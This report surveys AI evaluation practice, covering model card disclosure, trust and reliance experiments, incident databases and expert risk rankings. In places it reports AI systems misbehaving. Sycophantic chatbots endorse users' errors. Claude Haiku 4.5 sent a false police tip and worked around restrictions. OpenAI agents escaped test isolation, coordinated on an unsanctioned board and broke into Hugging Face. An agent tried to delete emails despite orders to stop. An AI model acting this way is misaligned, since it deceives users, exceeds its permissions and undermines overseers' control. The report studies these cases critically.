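Some widely used products have no card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) looked for cards for 14 image and video generators. Several, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had none, and only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The other developers may have safeguards they haven't documented.

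Even detailed cards can be hard to compare. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that AI companies often test for different things. When they do report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tools or settings.

### Which social impacts developers report

The most direct evidence on which concerns developers test comes from Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They examined what developers published when they released 186 models, as well as 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They also interviewed ten people who worked for developers.

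Annotators scored the reports on seven kinds of social impact. A report got 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test and its context. This table gives the share of the 186 release reports that scored 0.

| Kind of impact | Reports that scored 0 |
|---|---|
| Working conditions of people who label data and moderate content | 91.9% |
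| Privacy and data protection | 82.8% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67.2% |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65.1% |
| Environmental costs | 58.6% |
| Financial costs | 53.8% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50.0% |

Two-thirds of the reports had no evaluation of bias, although bias was one of the first concerns researchers tested for. The figures for environmental impact and financial costs somewhat overstate disclosure, because a report could score 1 just by giving technical details, such as the type of chip, from which someone might estimate the impact or cost.

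Reporting on bias and the environment has also declined. Meta published detailed bias results for its early models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent one. One company interviewee said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay", and that companies often run evaluations only when these help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. Some of the zeros are therefore probably for tests that nobody ran, and others may be for results that a company chose not to publish.

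Outside evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. These averages exaggerate the difference because Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies by topic. A study entered the sample because it covered that topic, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for every topic it left out. Still, outsiders supplied much of the detailed evidence on bias and sensitive content. They supplied none on working conditions, which they can't study properly unless developers reveal whom they employ and on what terms.

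The scores measure how much detail a report gives, so a badly designed test could still score 3. The study also excludes subjects such as biosecurity, so a developer that scored 0 throughout might still have tested thoroughly for dangerous capabilities.

### What disclosure is good for

A well-documented system can still be bad, and the index gives a developer the same point for publishing alarming test results as for publishing reassuring ones. A high score also does not guarantee detailed evaluations. IBM came first on the index, but the two IBM releases in Reuel and colleagues' sample averaged no more than 1.5 out of 3 on any of the seven impacts.

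Companies also argue that disclosure can help attackers. Google told the index's researchers that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its models. It also warned that information about training data could make poisoning easier. These concerns are reasonable for some technical details but hardly apply to water use or the pay of data workers. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google, described how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose these protections in the detail the index requires with little or no loss of security.

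Companies can give regulators more sensitive information in private. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest what developers should report about powerful models they use in-house, where outsiders have little oversight. Their proposals cover both public system cards and the private reports that new laws require. But Partnership on AI warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that private disclosure alone can't create the trust and accountability that public disclosure makes possible.

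A third objection is that developers treat transparency as a form to fill in. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that developers often warn in a model card's safety section that the model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or the conditions in which safeguards fail. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation, so user demand doesn't seem to be solving the problem.

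This objection is true of many cards, but it is a reason to ask for more specific facts. Disclosure is useful mainly because it lets other people check claims about fairness, security and safety. An auditor who had the exact version of the résumé screener, its instructions and access to run it could repeat the developer's fairness test with different names. A general warning that the screener may be biased would not make that possible.

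## Trust: surveys and experiments on reliance

Trust is a user's attitude toward a system, so more of it helps only if the system deserves it, whereas more fairness, security, safety or transparency is better, other things being equal. Even if a company disclosed everything about its résumé screener, a recruiter might still follow it when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

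The classic account of trust comes from organisational research. In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. They argued that people base this willingness on three judgements about the other party: its ability (whether it is competent), its benevolence (whether it means well towards them) and its integrity (whether it keeps to principles they accept). A recruiter might believe that the screener reads résumés accurately but suspect that its maker cares more about sales than about good hiring.

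John Lee and Katrina See applied the idea to automation in 2004. In their account, trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much misuse it by relying on it where it fails, and people who trust it too little stop using it when it would help them. Trust should also be specific, so the recruiter might reasonably trust the screener to add up years of employment but not to judge character.

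*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Alon Jacovi and colleagues, adds that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, researchers can test this by making the system worse at its task and checking whether trust falls. If the recruiter trusts the screener because it sounds confident, trust would not fall, so it is unwarranted even if the screener is excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

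Some philosophers object that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. In 1986, Annette Baier argued that betrayal requires trust, and that someone who merely relies on another person can only be disappointed. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. A screener likewise has no goodwill towards the recruiter and has promised nothing, so any betrayal would have to come from the company that sold it.

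This objection is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "trustworthy AI", which can draw attention away from the people responsible. The objection matters less for experiments, because researchers can observe whether someone follows a system's advice without deciding whether that counts as trust.

### What surveys ask

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne team worked independently, with funding from the consulting firm KPMG. They asked, "How willing are you to trust AI?", about AI in general or about a particular use. Overall, 46% were willing, 35% unwilling and 19% neither. The 46% includes people who answered "somewhat willing", and the study's headline figure of 54% who are "wary" combines the 35%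 who were unwilling with the 19% who were neither.

Respondents were most willing to trust AI in healthcare (52%) and least willing in human resources (42%). The share willing to trust AI overall ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. Half of the respondents were university-educated, a group that reported more trust, so the worldwide figure may be somewhat too high.

More people considered AI systems trustworthy (58%) than were willing to trust them. While 65% believed that AI systems give accurate output and a helpful service, only 52% believed that they are safe, secure and ethically sound.

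The polling company Morning Consult instead asks people whether they trust a named AI brand to "do the right thing" a lot, some, not much or not at all. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) draws mainly on the company's surveys up to the end of April 2026, with between 700 and 5,000 responses a month for each brand in each country. The question is closer to one about integrity than one about ability. A person could think a company honest and still refuse to rely on its chatbot for a diagnosis, so trust could rise in one survey and fall in the other without contradiction.

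### Why people use systems they do not trust

In the 2025 study, 66% of people used AI regularly, many more than were willing to trust it. Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022. Over the next two years, the share of people there willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees using it at work rose from 54% to 67%.

People who trusted AI more tended to use it more, but the correlation was 0.48, which leaves most of the variation in use unexplained. One reason is that people can find a tool useful while worrying about its effects on society. Another is pressure, since half of employees felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. Using AI also doesn't always make a person vulnerable, since someone who asks a chatbot for gift ideas, for example, can ignore the bad ones.

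Low trust in AI, as reported in surveys, is weak evidence that people use it carefully. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

Gillespie and colleagues think experience has made people more aware of AI's limitations. If so, some of the decline in trust may reflect better calibration. A survey can't settle this, because it doesn't record how much trust the systems each person used deserved.

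### How a reliance experiment works

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The researchers know the right answers and include some cases in which the advice is wrong, so they can count how often people follow wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject right advice (under-reliance).

Suppose a recruiter must judge whether each of 100 applicants has managed staff. The recruiter alone would judge 70 correctly, and the AI judges 80 correctly. The employer tries two versions of the AI that give the same advice, but one words it more confidently.

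| Recruiter's first answer | AI's advice | Applicants | Right at the end, plain version | Right at the end, confident version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **84** | **80** |

With the plain version, the recruiter is right 84 times, more often than either the recruiter or the AI alone. The recruiter trusts the confident version more and follows it in 26 of the 30 disagreements instead of 18. Of the eight additional AI answers the recruiter accepts, two are right and six are wrong, so the total falls to 80.

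The same increase in trust would help if the advice were better. If the AI were right in 28 of the 30 disagreements, and the recruiter accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice at the same rates as before, the expected number of right answers in those cases would rise from 24 to 25.6.

### Whether explanations help

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people spot bad AI advice. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right. The joint accuracy of person and AI was no higher with explanations than when participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

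More encouragingly, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in a 2023 study using maze puzzles that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check. A recruiter using the screener can quickly check an explanation like "has never managed staff" against the résumé, but "lacks leadership potential" gives them nothing to look up.

### Flattering chatbots

In the standard experiment, the AI's advice doesn't depend on what the person thinks. In a real conversation, users often state their opinion first, and a sycophantic chatbot may adapt its answer to match it. If the AI in the example always repeated the recruiter's first answer, the recruiter would be right only 70 times and would never see a disagreement that might cast doubt on the AI.

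In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot that endorsed users' mistaken beliefs with one that corrected them. They asked 24 students to repair two machine-learning programs, each containing four planted errors. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. Each student used a different chatbot for each program.

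Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the correcting chatbot, but only 5% with the agreeable one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two as equally reliable and relied on them about equally often, and 71% noticed no difference. The two groups of interactions differed in how often the advice students followed was bad, which neither a trust rating nor a count of how often they followed advice would have shown.

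The study was small, and the chatbot that corrected students probably had more information than an ordinary one, because another model that had been given the solutions first identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to it. The researchers also encouraged students to state their theories, because the two chatbots behaved similarly when someone just asked what was wrong with the code.

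Personal advice is harder to score, but flattery may be most likely there. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

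After the live chats, people with the approving chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot 8% higher on capability and 9% higher on integrity, and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the study, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), capability included "dependable" and "meticulous", and integrity included "truthful" and "goodwill", so the scale measures something close to Mayer's three judgements.

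The live chats, however, don't show that people trusted worse advice. The researchers instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified, and some users may have been in the right. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point because the crowd's verdict gives at least a rough standard. None of the experiments included a neutral reply for comparison, so part of the gap in trust may come from people's dislike of criticism.

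One of the experiments also tested whether labelling advice as AI-written protects people from being misled. All 801 participants read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, by about half a point for capability and one point for integrity on a scale from 0 to 7. But approving replies shifted both groups' views of the dispute equally. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may therefore lower their stated trust without making them harder to mislead.

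*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary GPT-5.4-mini chatbot, given no special instructions, with two versions told to flatter the user mildly or strongly and one told to put accuracy before agreement. In a test of factual questions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. The accuracy-first version ended with 81.9% of its answers right, the ordinary one with 59.6% and the strongly flattering one with 8.7%. Yet when 200 people discussed policy questions with the chatbots, they trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one, rating it 3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26.

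Extra flattery did not raise trust significantly above the ordinary chatbot's level, perhaps because that chatbot was already agreeable. In another test, the ordinary chatbot sided with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The people who rated the chatbots had not seen the factual test, and they may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone. In a separate study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

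Over longer periods, flattery may change whom people turn to for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with an AI over three weeks or had no AI. Those with a flattering AI became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for people with a neutral AI. The change was linked to feeling understood and not to greater certainty, which suggests people can come to depend on a chatbot for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

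Some users notice flattery and trust the chatbot less because of it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one ChatGPT user complained, "I can't trust its evaluation." But only about 1.3% of the discussions in that study raised this problem, and people who don't notice flattery won't complain about it.

### Measuring the match between reliance and reliability

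To measure whether people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, an evaluator needs cases with known answers, including some in which the system gives bad advice. The results should include how often people reject right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, as well as the accuracy of the person alone, the system alone and the two combined. In the recruiter example, an average trust rating would show only that people liked the confident version better. That version raises the share of right advice accepted from 80% to 90%, but it cuts the share of wrong advice rejected from 80% to 20%.

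Repeating the experiment with a deliberately weakened system would test whether people's trust is warranted. If they follow the weakened system just as often, they are responding to something other than its reliability.

Some taxonomies treat over-reliance as a risk in itself. The MIT repository has a subdomain for it, but none specifically about ignoring good advice. An evaluator who used the repository as a checklist could miss cases where a doctor dismisses a correct warning from an AI system.

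The method works poorly for questions with no agreed answer, including much personal advice. Experiments may also make people more careful than usual, because participants encounter many errors and know that researchers are watching. Over-reliance could therefore be worse in ordinary work than in experiments.

For the police face search, such a test would cover the officers' checks that the National Physical Laboratory left out. Evaluators could give officers lists of candidates whose identities the evaluators already know, leave the right person off some lists, and count how often officers pursue the wrong person or reject the right one.

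## Recorded incidents with deployed systems

Incident databases collect cases in which something went wrong in the use of AI outside researchers' experiments, such as a lawyer filing invented citations or a robotaxi driving into a flooded road. They can reveal harms that no evaluator thought to test for. But somebody has to notice each case, publish it and enter it in the database, and some cases are lost at each step.

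### From news story to database entry

Anyone can submit a published source to the AI Incident Database, a public archive, and its editors also look for cases themselves. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors to answer before they create an entry: whether there is a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the harm, whether anyone suffered harm or came close to it, and whether the evidence is adequate.

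To judge cause, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near harm counts only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not. An invented legal citation becomes an incident when a lawyer files it, but not if someone catches it in a private draft.

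Editors check each entry against its sources but do not investigate the event, which is why so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". An entry shows that somebody publicly made an allegation, but doesn't always show that it is true.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify AI incidents in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on events that involve AI. Language models classify each event as an "incident" if AI led to harm, a "hazard" if it plausibly could, and unrelated otherwise. They then label the individual articles, and the most common label is used. Another model writes the summary and records the type of harm, its severity and who was affected. The OECD does not independently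 verify the news reports.

By mid-September 2026, the OECD monitor listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of the gap comes from what each counts. One OECD entry, for example, is a study in which AI agents in a simulation developed their own shorthand. The two also treat later news differently. Editors at the AI Incident Database attach a lawsuit to the event that caused it. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event.

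### Harm that happened and harm that might have

In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) present a scheme for coding incidents, developed at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) after they had annotated about 100 of them. Their framework defines an AI harm as one that occurred or could have occurred, affects someone or something, and is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. A self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 met this definition because its model had been slow to recognise the pedestrian. When a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, there was no such link, because the crash happened after staff had not set the brakes.

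The framework separates harm events, in which harm definitely occurred, from harm issues, in which it reasonably could have. Near-misses are harm issues in which harm was imminent. This table applies the two databases' definitions to three examples from Hoffmann and Frase.

| What a self-driving car does | CSET framework | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a red light and injures a pedestrian | Harm event | Incident | Incident |
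| Runs a red light, and the pedestrian jumps clear | Near-miss | Incident, as near harm | Hazard |
| Runs a red light on an empty road | Harm issue | At most an issue | Hazard |

Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm, such as an injury, lost money or a damaged car, is material, so a third party can verify it. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of privacy, cannot be observed directly. One event can involve both. The Dutch tax authority, using a risk model, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. This put them in debt, which is tangible harm. The authority also disproportionately accused immigrant families, which is intangible harm.

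CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. For example, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, which some might call a disappointment for the fans and others might call emotional distress. When CSET adapted the framework to the AI Incident Database, it stopped separating intangible harms that had happened from those that might have, because the reports often lacked enough detail. Records of unfair treatment are therefore harder to code reliably than records of crashes.

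Severity is also hard to code. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check on software that uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database. Two experts independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Several models agreed with the experts' final, joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, though this is a low standard for severity. The team also used the same ten incidents to improve its instructions for one of the five coding schemes, so it still needs to test those instructions on new incidents.

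### A study of 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of incidents with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. It covers all 499 relevant cases from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. For each case, two researchers recorded the type of output, up to two harms, up to two groups of people harmed, and every failure that contributed. They coded a random tenth of the cases together as training, coded the rest independently, and resolved every disagreement through discussion.

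| Category of harm | Times recorded | Most common harm in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Swamping places meant for human work (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
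| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Exclusion and cyberattacks (11 each) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution and excessive energy use (1 each) |

Li and colleagues had not found the harm of "swamping places meant for human work" in earlier taxonomies. Several magazines, for instance, closed their online submission pages because poor AI-written stories had overwhelmed their editors.

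Failures in how people used the system contributed to 301 of the 499 incidents (60%), failures in development and testing to 118, in design to 112, and at release to 9. An incident could involve more than one of these. The most common single failure was malicious use, with 198 incidents, many of them involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people. The next most common were problematic data collection (86), such as scraping people's material from the internet without their consent, and undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), such as a student handing in AI-written work.

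Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as an executive whose voice a fraudster cloned, or a woman whose face appeared in fake pornography. All but one of the autonomy harms fell on people or organisations other than the user. When the user was harmed, the most common failure was hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact.

A tool that makes a convincing deepfake may be working as its developer intended. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's capabilities mostly address harm to its users, and that protecting everyone else also requires studying how people use the model. When they could identify the software used to make fake nude images, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. A test of whether a company's own chatbot refuses such requests would not have covered that software.

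The exact shares are less reliable. Where a report didn't say whether harm had occurred, the researchers coded the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong and the owner suffered greatly. Deepfakes also attract reporters, and developers have little reason to publicise failures they find themselves.

An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite pattern, with mostly unintended harm that fell on the system's user. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. This is plausible, since a face classifier can't impersonate anyone, but the earlier study also used language models to code the incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method.

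### The latest counts

The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted into ten groups.

| Group | New entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | A cloned voice in a fake kidnapping call |
| Political influence | 25 | Fake television news before an election |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | Invented citations in a court filing |
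| Robots and vehicles | 18 | A robotaxi obstructing an ambulance |
| Sexual abuse imagery | 12 | Fake nude pictures of school pupils |
| Other misuse of identity or synthetic media | 12 | A false announcement of an actor's death |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 | A chatbot allegedly reinforcing a man's delusions |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | An agent trying to delete emails despite orders to stop |
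| Public institutions and civil rights | 8 | A wrongful arrest after a false face match |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Hiring tools allegedly scoring applicants in secret |

Atherton warns that these figures partly reflect what the editors chose to research. After seeing reports of fake media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases, and 14 of the 25 entries on political influence concern Kosovo. Without them, the political influence group would have been no larger than the chatbot group. The batch was also larger than Atherton's roundups for November to January (108 incidents) and February to April (109), but such searches may account for much of the increase.

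Across the whole database, the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that malicious actors are the most common risk domain, mainly because of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Only 2% of recorded incidents arose before deployment, compared with 13% of the risks in the published lists that Slattery and colleagues reviewed. Outsiders seldom hear about failures that developers catch before release.

### Why a count is not a rate

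The number of recorded incidents depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

An incident database supplies only a count of recorded incidents. Suppose chatbot A has 20 entries and a billion conversations, while chatbot B has 5 entries and 10 million conversations. B has fewer entries but 25 times as many per conversation. If journalists also uncover one in 100 of A's harms and only one in 1,000 of B's, B causes 250 times as many harms per conversation. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of use and an account of what the database misses.

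The share of incidents that gets recorded depends heavily on the press. In March 2023, more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English, according to Hoffmann and Frase. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and to miss harm inside private organisations. Delays in recording incidents also distort trends. The 2026 batch includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021, which followed a police facial recognition search in Maryland.

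Slow harms rarely appear in the two databases that Li and colleagues used because both define an incident as a single event. A gradual loss of critical thinking among people who rely on chatbots, for example, does not happen on a particular date. Li and colleagues recorded over-reliance once in 499 incidents, although two in three employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it.

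Unexplained decisions are also hard to find in the records, because an applicant who never learns why a résumé screener rejected her has nothing to report. Li and colleagues attributed only three incidents to a lack of transparency about what a model could do.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, although nobody had attacked the model. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal use, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune and The Business Times reported that month that the tip had ended up as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

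The tip was a safety failure because the model acted outside its task in a way that could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. It was also misinformation, but testing whether a chatbot gives users true answers would not have caught it, because the false statement went to someone else.

The delay raises a question of transparency. Anthropic could not report what it had not yet detected, so better monitoring might have shortened the delay more than a stricter disclosure policy. The incident also involves trust, because a tip line works only if detectives can take its tips seriously, and because the police depended on Anthropic to tell them what its model had done.

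A database that allows one category per incident would record only part of this. The MIT team suggests scoring how relevant each category is to an incident instead. The tip also may not count as an incident. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors that stay inside testing, but the tip reached a real police force. An editor could call it near harm, because something outside the model kept detectives from acting on it, or dismiss it as ordinary spam.

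Anthropic called the impact of all these actions minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. That precaution makes sense even if the tip did no damage, because the same behaviour on another website might have.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

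OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test without an outside attacker directing them, which was a safety failure for OpenAI. They also got into Hugging Face's systems without permission, which was a security breach for Hugging Face. In the terms that NIST, NSA and CISA use, the agents were the source of a control incident and Hugging Face was the target of a cybersecurity incident. Hugging Face had to close the route the agents had used, while OpenAI had to find out why its isolation failed and why so many agents joined in.

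The coding scheme of Li and colleagues does not fit this case well. Their category of malicious use assumes a human wrongdoer, so the closest match is probably a failure of safety guardrails, which they recorded in only 13 incidents. They found that most failures came from use, but that finding applies to tools that people operated and may not hold as agents act more often on their own.

### What incident handling lacks

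NIST held a workshop on incident management in May 2026 with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of the resulting report, identifies several areas for further work. NIST's guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents need updating, and model developers may need new resources to prepare for incidents. Organisations also need to work on monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information. Developers, the organisations that deploy their models, and users need a clearer division of responsibility.

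The false tip shows why monitoring and information sharing matter, because the police could not respond to something nobody had told them about. The Hugging Face break-in shows why responsibility is difficult to assign, since the company that had to repair its systems had neither developed nor used the agents.

NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for the workshop, proposed separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm from misuse or malfunction. An event like the break-in would need both kinds of expertise. The target's cybersecurity team would have to trace the intrusion, but only the developer would have the agents' instructions, messages and activity records.

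## How experts and the public rank the concerns

Researchers have also asked experts to estimate how likely or severe future harms are, because incident counts and published lists of risks don't show this. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository.

### How the Delphi study worked

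The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, the researchers share the group's answers and reasons without names, and each expert can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Reading each other's reasons can also reveal that two experts disagreed only because they understood a question differently.

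The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by late 2030. The researchers defined each level for ten areas of harm, including these four:

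| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
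| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, or worse |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression at global scale | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

A risk's severity score is the average level, weighted by probability. One expert on discrimination, for example, gave 70% to "substantial" and 30% to "severe", which makes a score of

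0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3

Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

### The most severe risks

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with mitigations |
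|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking, that could cause mass harm | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
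| False information that AI systems spread inadvertently | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, and partly different people rated each risk, so the order within the table means little.

The experts gave false information a much lower chance of catastrophe than dangerous capabilities but almost the same severity score, so they must have expected more damage from it in non-catastrophic outcomes. Without the catastrophic outcomes, the average severity of false information is (3.44 − 5 × 0.128) / (1 − 0.128), or 3.21, compared with 3.08 for dangerous capabilities.

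Misinformation still ranks high on a wider list of concerns. The experts put false information among the five most severe of 24 risks, although fewer than half of the published frameworks in the repository mention misinformation.

Mitigations lowered every risk's severity score, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The chance fell most for risks where it started high. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, or their chances may have had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in a single sentence, so experts could have imagined very different policies.

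### Where fairness, privacy, security and transparency fall

Discrimination, loss of privacy, security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency all ranked outside the top five, and the experts gave each at most a 10% chance of catastrophe after mitigation. Overreliance, the risk closest to misplaced trust, ranked 20th by severity. The experts still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

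An overall ranking can also mislead a particular buyer. The experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Health care received a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance, and they rated finance highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems. A hospital that tested only for the top five risks overall would neglect three of the risks it is most exposed to.

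The scale puts transparency and trust at a disadvantage because it has columns for unequal treatment and privacy but none for them. If nobody can find out why a résumé screener rejects people, that counts only through another harm, such as discrimination that goes undetected.

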